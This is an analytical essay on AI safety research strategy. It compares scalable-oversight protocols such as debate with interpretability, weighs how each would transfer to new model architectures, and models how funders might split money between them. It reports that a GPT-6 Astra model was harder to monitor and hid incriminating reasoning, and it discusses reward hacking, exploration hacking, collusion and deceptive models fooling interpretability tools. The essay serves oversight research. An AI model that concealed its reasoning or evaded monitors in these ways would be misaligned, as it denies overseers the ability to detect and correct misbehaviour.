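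An incomplete record of a model's reasoning can still be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) says that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. By April 2026, OpenAI was using this monitoring to detect reward hacking, according to Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what happened in the Hugging Face incident.

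Korbak and colleagues listed several threats to chain-of-thought monitoring, including new architectures, more reinforcement learning, and training that acts on the reasoning directly or indirectly. They suggested that developers consider monitorability before adopting an architecture and document the decision when they release the model. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) sets a stricter condition for such safety cases, requiring the most advanced AI systems to "keep looking like LLMs" with readable reasoning. Developers might meet this condition by protecting that reasoning during training or by training another model to translate the system's internal reasoning into text.

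### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning, and called this limitation reassuring.

Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra said the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Gizmodo quotes the model's system card as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

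OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. It reports that Astra is better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol did. That is encouraging, but some of the drop could reflect weaker monitoring instead of better behavior if the system that raised the flags relied on the model's written reasoning.

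The overview does not attribute the decline to a particular cause. According to Kahn, Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture changes. In November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study of several possible causes. They found that models that were better at predicting text could do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some architecture changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

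These are indirect measures. The magazine Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at avoiding monitors. Pachocki and colleagues still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Their findings also make Pachocki's earlier comparison of Astra with GPT-4 less reassuring, because a model can do more reasoning in each pass without becoming deeper.

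So a method that relies on written reasoning can become less useful even if developers keep the transformer, because the models improve or their training changes. The November study is better evidence of this than Astra because it identifies causes unrelated to architecture. Astra's architecture reportedly changed as well.

Developers can preserve some monitorability by spending more on computation. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a shorter one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation for the same result. A company that serves millions of requests therefore has a financial reason to choose the larger model, which is harder to monitor.

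More text does not always help the overseer. Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. The checking model missed more than twice as many violations when it received the full written reasoning along with the actions. This was a single comparison, and OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Debates between similar models, which Irving recommends, carry the same risk.

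Debate should be less vulnerable than chain-of-thought monitoring to a shift toward silent reasoning, because a model can still write arguments for a judge afterward. For overseers who need to know how the model reached its answer, OpenAI's overview calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, and Pachocki and colleagues mention actions and activations as other sources of evidence. Interpretability could be a hedge for chain-of-thought monitoring, because retrained probes could still read a looped transformer's activations. Researchers would first have to learn which repetitions of the loop contain the information they need.

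## What researchers and funders assume about the next architecture

Developers have begun to modify the transformer, but that does not show how much they will eventually change it. Most safety plans rely on a guess about this, and a few state the guess explicitly.

### Google DeepMind's planning assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind intends to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The first of the paper's five core assumptions is that the current paradigm will remain the main way of improving AI for the foreseeable future.

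They use "paradigm" to mean three general ideas: using more computing power and data, relying on learning and search to turn these into abilities, and finding algorithms that use computing power and data more efficiently. They give systems that hardly learn at all and emulations of human brains as examples of what would fall outside it.

They consider two ways the assumption could fail. The first is that progress within the paradigm stalls. Against this, they cite estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models has halved about every eight months. After five more years at these rates, the largest runs would use roughly 1,000 times as much computing power, and each unit would do the work of about 180 today. A study by the research organization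 Epoch found that a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's should be technically feasible by 2030.

The second is that a new paradigm replaces the current one. Shah and colleagues think this unlikely in the near term because companies have invested heavily in the current approach, most AI researchers are trained in it, and no alternative they know of comes close to competing. But they acknowledge that as training gets more expensive, companies have more to gain from a cheaper alternative. OpenAI's reported use of a looped transformer fits this pattern, since such designs can match standard ones with less computing power.

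The two failures would have very different consequences. If progress stalled, much of DeepMind's safety research would no longer be relevant, and neither would the danger it addresses. If a new paradigm took over, Shah and colleagues say that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate and that they would have to fundamentally rethink their approach.

In episode 45 of the podcast AXRP, Filan asked Samuel Albanie, who worked on this part of the paper, whether giving up transformers would violate the assumption. Albanie said it would not, because he sees transformers as a natural continuation of convolutional networks, and a further step in the same direction would still fit. Even replacing gradient descent with an evolutionary algorithm might fit, he said, because that is also a form of search. He called the assumption one of the "looser" ones in the plan and expected DeepMind to revise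 the plan within about five years anyway.

The assumption therefore covers almost every architecture discussed so far. State-space models, text diffusion and looped transformers would all count as part of the current paradigm, and so would a robot controller that learned by trial and error. Such a broad assumption is easy to accept, but the evidence for it is little help in predicting whether future systems will use language or whether today's interpretability findings will apply to them.

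It matters more for oversight protocols, which depend on training. Shah and colleagues expect future AI systems to learn from signals about whether their actions are good or bad, so they want those signals to be reliable. Debate and amplification are meant to provide them. Albanie acknowledged that this assumes something about how developers will train the model. Filan replied that a quite different kind of learner could still use the same signals as evidence about its goals. In DeepMind's plan, interpretability has a supporting role in strengthening both training and monitoring.

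One part of DeepMind's plan depends on the present architecture. Shah and colleagues leave to future work the problem of goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it reasons and forms new concepts during use. They do so partly because current architectures sacrifice long sequential reasoning for efficient training, so reasoning powerful enough to cause goal drift might require significant architectural innovation. Looped transformers can do more sequential reasoning, so a new architecture could undermine this part of the plan even if the paradigm, as DeepMind defines it, continued.

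### Arguments for a larger change

Wentworth considers it nearly certain that safety research will change paradigms before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, even though his natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that different systems will learn similar concepts. He thinks researchers can make steady progress on small problems only after someone has solved the central problem of their field. If the current paradigm can't solve the central problem of AI safety, its small advances probably won't help with the paradigm that does. He doubts that a vastly superhuman system would run neural networks or reason in human language, and he has trouble naming any current safety technique that would work on it.

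A researcher who disagreed with him replied that many fields advance by improving parts that work together. Someone can develop better training data without knowing which architecture will use it, and a design as different as Mamba can keep many components of earlier ones. This researcher also expects very different systems eventually, but thinks AI could take over safety research before they arrive, in which case people would never have to study the new paradigm.

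The disagreement is thus partly about who will do the work. Wentworth thinks people can't safely hand it to AI systems, because the systems might produce research that looks convincing but fails in the next paradigm, and only people who understood how results carry over would notice. Detecting such research is the oversight problem that Buhl and colleagues' debate safety case addresses in low-stakes settings.

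Steven Byrnes, who also studies AI safety, predicts a more specific change. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects superintelligence to come from an undiscovered learning algorithm that resembles the human brain's. His main evidence is the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome. Yet this single design, unchanged, allowed people to invent farming, computers and rockets. By contrast, he writes, no existing AI system could start a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help.

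This argument shows that some learning algorithm can do what people do, but not that language models can't. Byrnes says he is stating a belief on that point and does not argue for it in the essay. He also guesses that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. This is his impression of his colleagues, so it is weak evidence about what they think and even weaker evidence about who is right.

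If Byrnes is right, researchers in both programs would have little time to adapt their methods to a new architecture. He thinks the new kind of AI could be trained on something like one gaming graphics card and, once it began to look impressive, might need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. He expects no period in which a company deploys a weaker version, which is when researchers would retrain their probes or repeat their debate experiments. Only work completed beforehand would help, such as the debate theorems, studies of human judges and general methods that need little adaptation.

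A brain-like system might still use language. People have brains and can argue in words, so a debate with such a system is conceivable. But Byrnes expects it to start from random settings, without the pretraining that current debate proposals rely on, and to be more prone to scheming and deception than language models are.

In a later conversation, *Interview with Steven Byrnes on His Mainline Takeoff*, Byrnes still expected the next generation of AI to be qualitatively different. Readers of his original essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, proposed more gradual paths. One argued that a weaker version of any new paradigm would appear first, perhaps combined with language models, and would take some time to pass through the human range of ability. Another expected AGI to look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". Researchers would then have time to adapt, and the combined system could probably still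 explain itself in words.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, is a prominent critic of language models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he thinks the first AGI may use deep learning but will not be a language model. Gary Marcus, another critic, expects a combination of deep learning and something else. LeCun's prediction is compatible with DeepMind's assumption, because a system that learned about the world from video would still rely on learning and large amounts of computing power. But such a system could make most of the debate experiments impossible to repeat.

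### Forecasts from a rule of thumb

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* also gives one of the few numerical forecasts. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which things that have lasted a long time are likely to last longer. Its figures match a simple formula. If something has already lasted t years, the chance that it lasts at least s more is

t / (t + s)

Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the chance that they go another three years without an equally important successor is 9/12, or 75%, and the chance that one appears in that time is 25%. For a change as large as deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years. The next table applies the rule to two more of the essay's landmarks.

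| A change as large as | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multilayer neural networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years |

The forecast depends almost entirely on what counts as a change of paradigm, which Albanie and Byrnes disagree about. The formula uses no information about AI except a date, and it doesn't distinguish between inventing an architecture and adopting it, although Mamba has existed for several years without replacing the transformer.

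Filan suggested a similar rule in his interview with Albanie, under which a paradigm that has lasted 12 years has about a 1 in 12 chance of ending in any given year. That gives about a 35% chance of a change over the five years that DeepMind's plan covers. Neither rule is reliable enough to show that a change is coming, but both make it hard to justify treating the chance as negligible.

The essay's point about speed may be more useful than its probabilities. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because companies had to scale up. They now have the computing power to train a large model with a new design quickly. Interpretability researchers explained their first circuit in a transformer language model 34 months after GPT-2's release. If a new design went from the laboratory to millions of users in one year, a similar delay would leave it unexplained for most of its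 first two years of use.

The essay also argues that companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling up language models keeps improving them. If so, a change would come when progress stalled, which would give safety researchers some warning. The argument seems more plausible for wholesale replacements than for modifications such as looped transformers, which companies can adopt just because they are cheaper.

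### Direct and indirect transfer

Even someone who expects a new kind of AI has reasons to study language models. This research could help if the new system is at least as capable as today's models but not vastly superhuman, and if its developers can train it to do particular things. Researchers could repeat the work on the new system, or use trusted language models to help train and oversee it.

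Behavioral tests transfer most directly. A test of whether an AI agent sabotages a task, for example, requires only that the new system can attempt the task. Many experiments would also be easy to repeat. In one type, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden goal, and other teams try to discover it. In another, researchers train a model in an environment that rewards cheating and observe whether it becomes less trustworthy elsewhere. The old results might not hold for the new system, but the experimental designs would still be useful, and AI coding assistants could do much of the work of rerunning the experiments.

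Interpretability research also transfers directly, though less reliably. Researchers could keep their improvements to methods such as sparse autoencoders. If the new system's internal representations resembled those of language models, researchers might even be able to translate its activity into English. Research on written reasoning would transfer worst, because a successor might not reason in writing.

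Methods that judge a system by its behavior, including oversight protocols in the broad sense, therefore transfer more directly to a new architecture. Debate transfers less directly than simple behavioral tests because it also requires the new system to argue.

Indirect transfer depends as much on the judge as on the system under study. Shah and colleagues expect each generation of aligned AI systems to help align the next, which they call bootstrapping. They think this works only if developers have trained a model that shares the developers' aims, because such a model will do its best to help. Security measures that stop a misaligned model from causing harm do not make it help, and it might sabotage the research.

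This route also seems at first to favor protocols, because a language model could act as judge or critic for the new system, and anything researchers had learned about how language models judge would still apply. Irving's warning about mismatched debaters applies here, but it applies less to the protocol by Li and colleagues.

Interpretability also gains from the indirect route. If the overseer is a transformer, researchers could use findings about transformers to check whether it is honest or has a blind spot, even if those findings reveal nothing about the new system. These findings transfer worst by the direct route, but the indirect route doesn't require them to transfer. A developer who planned to have language models supervise a successor would therefore have a good reason to keep studying the internals of language models after the architecture changed.

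Both routes have a serious weakness because the new system may behave differently from language models in situations unlike its training. A questionnaire that reliably identifies flattery in language models might predict nothing about the new system's behavior. Training that makes a language model honest in debates might make another kind of system honest only when it expects a debate. Researchers could repeat every experiment and get similar results that no longer supported the same conclusions. Interpretability might help detect this by showing whether the same internal features were active in tests and in real use, if researchers could already identify those features in the new system.

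Another drawback of the indirect route is that language models that are better at helping with safety research might also be better at helping companies build the successor sooner.

### Resolution's portfolio

A nonprofit called Resolution shows how researchers with a large budget divide their bets. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn, founded it in 2026, originally under the name Sequent. Irving is one of the founders. In its launch announcement, Resolution said it planned to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. It has since announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, saying that $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power.

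The launch announcement listed five areas of interest:

| Area | What it studies | Main object |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Debate, amplification and related methods, through theory and experiments | Protocols |
| Game theory | How to design rules for agents with their own goals, and how such agents reason | Mostly protocols |
| Learning theory | How training determines what a network learns | Training |
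| Personas | Why certain traits occur together in a model's behavior, and how training changes them | Training and behavior |
| Heuristic arguments | What models know, and how often they fail in rare cases | Internals |

Personas matter because training one trait can change others. Irving gives the example of models that began to praise dictators after being trained to write insecure code without disclosing it.

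Resolution planned to start with some of these areas. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that the main initial bets were learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations (the theory of how goal-directed systems reason) and philosophy. They did not include heuristic arguments, the area closest to interpretability. His own favorite was a combination of personas, learning dynamics and scalable oversight. So the portfolio supports oversight protocols directly, but its other large bets concern training more than the internals of finished models.

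Resolution made this choice mainly for reasons other than the possibility of a new architecture. It wants stronger grounds for confidence before anyone trains a superintelligent system, expects AI to speed up theoretical research, and thinks its research areas can fill gaps in one another. Irving also argues that leading companies do almost no theory, so a theoretical organization adds something they lack.

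Irving expects a major change in the ability of AI systems, not in their architecture. He thinks that evidence from systems weaker than people may not apply to superintelligent ones, and he considers it plausible that superintelligent systems will arrive within two or three years. By early 2019 he had written a document arguing that language is enough to reach AGI. He chose protocols for a future in which language models continue to improve, so his support for debate is weak evidence that protocols are a good hedge against a new architecture.

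He comes closest to the architecture question with an analogy from physics. Engineers can describe a steel beam without modeling every atom in it, and he told 80,000 Hours that there may similarly be theories of alignment that "don't need to understand the architecture that we're using". He hopes for a theory of systems that combine fast computation with learned rules of thumb, whatever network produces them. Such a theory would transfer very well to a new architecture, but nobody has it yet.

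Theory also matters to him because experiments with current models can't show how a long debate between much more capable systems would go, even if the architecture never changes. Human debaters can exchange arguments for hours, but he says current models lose accuracy after a few turns.

The portfolio spreads the risk of a new architecture less than its variety suggests. Resolution expresses hope that learning theory will show which equilibria debate training can reach. That would strengthen the case for debate but also make debate depend on a theory of how networks learn. If a new system learned differently, researchers might lose both the theory and the assurance it gave to debate. Game theory and complexity theory would be less exposed because they make fewer assumptions about training.

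Irving would also keep funding other areas even if one looked clearly best, because each additional dollar spent on the same area tends to achieve less. A funder who thought protocols would transfer better might therefore still achieve more by giving the next dollar to interpretability. The reverse is also possible, and the grant is not evidence either way because it supports the whole portfolio.

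### Other criticism of interpretability

Some critics would give interpretability a lower priority even if transformers were never replaced. They accept that it has taught researchers much about deep learning, but they question how much another hour of work on it adds when funding is limited. They would rather that people who can do conceptual work spend their time on it, such as by clarifying what could go wrong and what a solution would require.

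Defenders of interpretability answer that researchers can't simply switch to conceptual work. Interpretability gives quick feedback, has established methods and is easy to enter for people trained in machine learning. Someone who would do good work on sparse autoencoders might do poor work on abstract questions or lose interest in them. Defenders also think the best conceptual work happens alongside experiments. Critics can accept this and still say that other experiments might be more useful, and that finding them takes conceptual thought.

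Researchers' skills matter for oversight protocols too. Some of the most transferable work on debate consists of proofs in complexity theory, which many machine learning researchers could not easily contribute to. Experiments on debate are more accessible, but their results depend more on current language models. A researcher's skills could therefore matter more than a moderate difference in how well oversight and interpretability research transfer to a new architecture.

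Byrnes has different objections. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* announces a revision of his series on brain-like AI. According to an automatically generated summary, he now says more about why interpretability will not be enough by itself, citing the scale of the systems, continual learning and competitive pressure. He gives priority to designing better reward functions, which define what a system learns to pursue. Reward design is part of neither oversight protocols nor interpretability, although the protocols also supply rewards.

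Of these obstacles, continual learning is the most relevant to a change of architecture. A system that keeps learning while people use it can develop new concepts after researchers have finished examining it. An explanation that was correct in January might be out of date by March, even if nobody has changed the design. Interpretability researchers could automate their tools and rerun them regularly, but a company facing competition might not wait for the results.

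Protocols have a similar problem, because a system that was honest when its debate training ended might not stay honest. The continued judging and retraining in Buhl and colleagues' plan could address this, but the company would have to keep paying for human verdicts.

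## Comparing the two bets: a worked calculation

A simple expected-value model can show which disagreements about architecture would change a funder's decision. In this model, a program's value is

V = W × (p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + p₃t₃)

W is what the program is worth if nothing changes. Each p is the probability of one of the three cases, and each t is the program's transfer in that case. All the inputs below are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own. Nobody has measured a transfer rate for either program.

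| Case | Probability | Protocols' transfer | Interpretability's transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| New architecture, language stays | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| New architecture, language goes | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If both programs are equally valuable today, W is 1 for each, and the totals are

Protocols: 0.50 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.83

Interpretability: 0.50 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.77

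The case where language stays contributes 0.105 to protocols' advantage over interpretability, and the case where it does not subtracts 0.045, for a net advantage of 0.06.

### How well the evidence supports the inputs

The evidence limits some of these numbers much more than others.

| Evidence | Input it informs | How closely |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about debate | Protocols' transfer | Loosely. They cover any debater with certain abilities but don't show which systems will have them. |
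| Debate experiments | Protocols' transfer if language stays | Loosely. Most used transformers, and results varied from model to model. |
| Research on convergence | Interpretability's transfer | Loosely. Similar features can come with different algorithms. |
| Interpretability experiments on other architectures | Interpretability's transfer if language stays | More closely than the rest, though mostly with small models. |
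| The earlier move to transformer language models | Both programs' transfer | Loosely. It was a single change, and it moved toward language. |
| Current use by developers | What each program is worth today | Loosely. Companies keep much of their training secret. |
| Forecasts | The three probabilities | Very loosely. Forecasters disagree about what counts as a new paradigm. |

Some evidence about interpretability also comes from before the transformer. Barez and colleagues describe studies from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers examined recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. The search for meaningful features has therefore moved from recurrent networks to transformers and, with Mamba, back to recurrent networks. The particular neurons they found were of no further use, which is consistent with a transfer well below 1.

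Experiments without language can be very weak evidence for a transfer for protocols higher than 0.1 if language goes. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a protocol on images of digits. The researchers selected 50 images that met a condition of their theory, and the task was to take a majority vote over random partial views of each image. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the answer alone, by sampling about as many views as it asked the prover about. The experiment is a proof of concept and gives almost no information about whether people could oversee a robot this way.

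### What reverses the order

Protocols keep 0.3 more of their value than interpretability if language stays and 0.3 less if it goes. With these transfers, protocols therefore lead whenever a new architecture is more likely to keep language than to drop it. If the probability of no change stays at 0.50 and q is the probability that language goes, the two programs are equal when

0.95 − 0.8q = 0.80 − 0.2q

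which gives q = 0.25. Protocols lead only below that. Someone who expects the next major systems to learn mainly from video, as LeCun's prediction might suggest, could reasonably choose a higher number. The overall chance of a new architecture affects the size of the lead but not which program has it, so forecasts of when the transformer will be replaced matter less here than forecasts of what will replace it.

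Defenders of interpretability reply that protocol results are just as tied to today's language models. If so, protocols' transfer in the case where language stays should be 0.6, the same as interpretability's, instead of 0.9. The overall figure for protocols then falls to 0.725, and interpretability leads. The two bets break even when protocols' transfer in that case is about 0.73, and the debate experiments are not precise enough to show whether the true value is above or below this.

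The value of each program today also matters. If the transfer is again 0.9 but protocols are worth only 0.8 times as much as interpretability when the architecture doesn't change, protocols score 0.8 × 0.83 = 0.664 against interpretability's 0.77. The more robust program is then the worse investment. To stay ahead, protocols would have to be worth at least 93% as much as interpretability today. The adjustment could also go the other way, since Potts can't yet point to a safety success for interpretability. If interpretability were worth 0.8 times as much as protocols, it would score 0.616 against their 0.83.

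### Whether the programs fail together

To see whether one program hedges the other, we can treat each transfer value as the probability that a program's results still hold. If the new architecture drops language, that probability is 0.1 for protocols and 0.4 for interpretability. If the two are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the probability that at least one holds is 0.46. But if protocols hold only where interpretability does, the probability that at least one holds is 0.40, the same as for interpretability alone.

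Correlation between failures matters even more when there are more safety techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, and using ten gives no more protection than using one.

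The next table applies the same reasoning to all three cases. "Greatest overlap" means that, within each case, the program less likely to hold never holds without the other.

| Chance that results hold | Protocols alone | Interpretability alone | At least one, if independent | At least one, with greatest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language stays | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Language goes | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
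| All three cases combined | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.905 | 0.875 |

Protocols are a good hedge for interpretability if future AI systems still use language, but they add little or nothing if those systems don't. Interpretability hedges protocols mainly in the second case. Because each program covers the other's weaker case, having both is better than having either one, even if the two overlap as much as possible.

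This advantage disappears if protocols can't work without interpretability. Buhl and colleagues expect to need new white-box techniques to rule out exploration hacking. If those techniques fail on a new architecture whenever the rest of interpretability does, protocols can't be more likely to hold than interpretability, whether or not language stays. Their chance of holding if language stays would be at most 0.6, and the overall chance that at least one program holds would be 0.77, no better than interpretability alone. The hedge therefore depends partly on whether researchers find ways to detect exploration hacking from behavior.

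Dung and Mai give some reason to think that the programs fail under different conditions. They assess seven safety techniques against seven general ways such techniques can fail. Their example of interpretability is representation engineering, a group of methods that includes steering. In their view, debate is vulnerable if the AI systems collude or if judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, while representation engineering is not. Representation engineering is vulnerable if a model becomes deceptive early in training, because the model might then learn to fool these methods. They think debate could expose such a model.

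They call the analysis exploratory, and the seven failures they consider don't include a change of architecture. They may also be too optimistic about debate and deception, since their confidence comes from the debate theorems, which don't rule out exploration hacking. Both techniques are also weak against a system that behaves well in training and then generalizes dangerously. A new architecture could make this more likely, because researchers would have less experience of how such systems generalize.

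### Dividing the money

Irving cites diminishing returns as a reason to fund several areas. Without them, a funder who cared only about expected value would give everything to the program with the higher total. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the benefits of funding a field with many different problems grow roughly with the logarithm of the money spent. Going from $1 million to $2 million then achieves about as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. As an example, he notes that US spending on drug development has grown exponentially while the number of new drugs approved has grown only about linearly.

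Suppose a funder gives a share x of a budget to protocols and the rest to interpretability, and neither has other funding. With logarithmic returns, the funder wants to maximize

V₁ log x + V₂ log (1 − x)

where V₁ and V₂ are the totals for protocols and interpretability. The best share for protocols is V₁ / (V₁ + V₂). Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic rule fails for very new and very mature fields, and cites a study in which returns in new fields followed a square root instead. The last column uses that rule.

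| Assumptions | Protocols | Interpretability | Protocols' best share, logarithmic | Protocols' best share, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.83 | 0.77 | 52% | 54% |
| Protocols transfer no better if language stays | 0.725 | 0.77 | 48% | 47% |
| Protocols worth 0.8 as much today | 0.664 | 0.77 | 46% | 43% |
| Interpretability worth 0.8 as much today | 0.83 | 0.616 | 57% | 64% |

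The better program changes from row to row, but the best split of funding stays fairly close to even. A funder who can divide the money can therefore make a reasonable decision without settling which program is better.

Existing funding may matter more. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is V divided by the amount already spent. If interpretability already had four times as much funding as protocols, the next dollar would achieve about 4.3 times as much in protocols as in interpretability with the original inputs, and 3.4 times as much even if protocols were worth only 0.8 as much today. A fourfold difference in funding is plausible. Of the papers that three leading machine learning conferences accepted between 2019 and mid-2026, 657 concern interpretability and 164 concern scalable oversight, judging by their titles and abstracts. However, paper counts are a poor measure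 of funding, and these omit much of the work inside companies and nonprofits.

### Spending now or later

A funder could also hold the money until the next architecture is clearer. The philosopher Toby Ord made a general case for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He described people as nearsighted about the future, because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. He thought specific research done early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. The early work might address the wrong danger or take the wrong approach, other people might have done it anyway, or later tools might have made it much easier.

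With the inputs used here, uncertainty about architecture can't explain a tenfold difference. The probability of no change is 0.50, so even research that lost all its value after any change would keep half its expected value, and waiting to learn the architecture could at most double that. With the transfers in the first table, waiting would raise the value of interpretability from 0.77 to 1 and that of protocols from 0.83 to 1, gains of about 30% and 20%.

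These gains disappear if the research comes too late, so waiting is worse than funding the work now if the chance of that is above 0.23 for interpretability or 0.17 for protocols. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord puts the chance that AI will transform the world within five years at about 1 in 5. On that estimate, waiting five years would be worth at most 0.80, slightly more than funding interpretability now and slightly less than funding protocols now. Neither margin is large enough to act on, and the next architecture might still be unknown after five years.

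Ord's argument is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2014, when he used surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. His median for transformative AI is now 2038. He still advises people to be less enthusiastic about approaches tailored to the present, noting that transformers did not exist nine years ago. He also thinks the field undervalues projects that take five years or more. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he recommended preparing for early AI while developing slower technical approaches.

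Other researchers put more weight on acting early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that, other things being equal, earlier work is better because nobody knows when each danger will arrive. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly funders should spend, and tentatively concludes that they should collectively spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They were spending at most 3% at the time. Neither work settles how to divide the money between protocols and interpretability.

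The 2014 essay is more useful for choosing projects within each program. Ord made exceptions for work that sets a field's direction, builds lasting skills or attracts more people, and for research whose steps have to follow one another. The debate theorems are an example of the last kind, because over eight years researchers repeatedly found and fixed problems in earlier protocols. More money at the end might not have replaced that time. Labeling thousands of features in one transformer is easier to postpone, unless the labels help with a model people are using now.

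### What a transfer test is worth

Some early research is worth doing mainly because it shows where later money should go. Suppose a funder has $100 million, must give all of it to one program, and values a total of 1 at $100 million. The funder thinks that, if language stays, the transfer for protocols is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.6. The average total for protocols is then 0.7775, compared with 0.77 for interpretability, so without more information the funder would choose protocols.

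With a perfect test, the funder would choose protocols if the answer was 0.9, for a value of 0.83, and interpretability if it was 0.6, for a value of 0.77. The average is 0.80, an improvement of 0.0225, or $2.25 million. Decision theorists call this improvement the expected value of perfect information, and *Value of Information* (2017) explains that no new information could be worth more. A test that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth about $1.2 million, so it would be a good investment at $200,000 but not at $2 million.

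The value of perfect information can't be negative, as *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) notes, but it can be zero. If the funder were sure that protocols' transfer was at least 0.8, protocols would be the better bet whatever the test result, and there would be no reason to pay for the test.

Health researchers use the same method to decide which uncertainties to study first. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) describes how to estimate the value of learning one input while the others remain uncertain. The next table gives this value for four inputs, keeping the others at their averages.

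| What the funder learns | Two equally likely answers | Most it could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols' transfer if language stays | 0.6 or 0.9 | $2.25 million |
| Interpretability's transfer if language goes | 0.2 or 0.6 | $1.1 million |
| Probability that language goes, with no change still at 0.50 | 0.05 or 0.25 | $1.9 million |
| Protocols' worth today, compared with interpretability | 0.8 or 1.2 times | $7.4 million |

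With these ranges, learning which program is more useful today is worth over three times as much as learning how well protocols transfer. The first question is probably also harder to answer, because researchers would have to compare the two programs on the same safety problem. A funder who splits the money between the programs would gain less from any of these answers, because an answer would only change the proportions.

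A funder can test transfer relatively cheaply because developers have already built several alternatives to the standard transformer. *DLM-Scope* found that using sparse autoencoder features to change a model's behavior often worked better in text diffusion models than in ordinary language models. For that use, the method's transfer would be above 1. But the paper tested a method, and a funder would also want to know how many existing findings still held in the new models.

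For debate, researchers could have two text diffusion models argue before a judge that had previously evaluated only transformers. If a critic improved the judge's score by 14 points with transformers and 10 points with diffusion models, the measured transfer would be 10/14, or about 0.71. This is just below the break-even value of 0.73, so the researchers would need many questions and several pairs of models to be confident which value is larger. They should also choose the tasks and the measure of success before seeing the results, since a different task could easily move the ratio to the other side of break-even.

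Tests are less informative about systems that don't use language. Researchers could try both programs on a small robot controller or a model that solves puzzles without words. But these have little in common with a dangerous system except the lack of language, so the transfers of 0.1 and 0.4 would remain mostly guesses.
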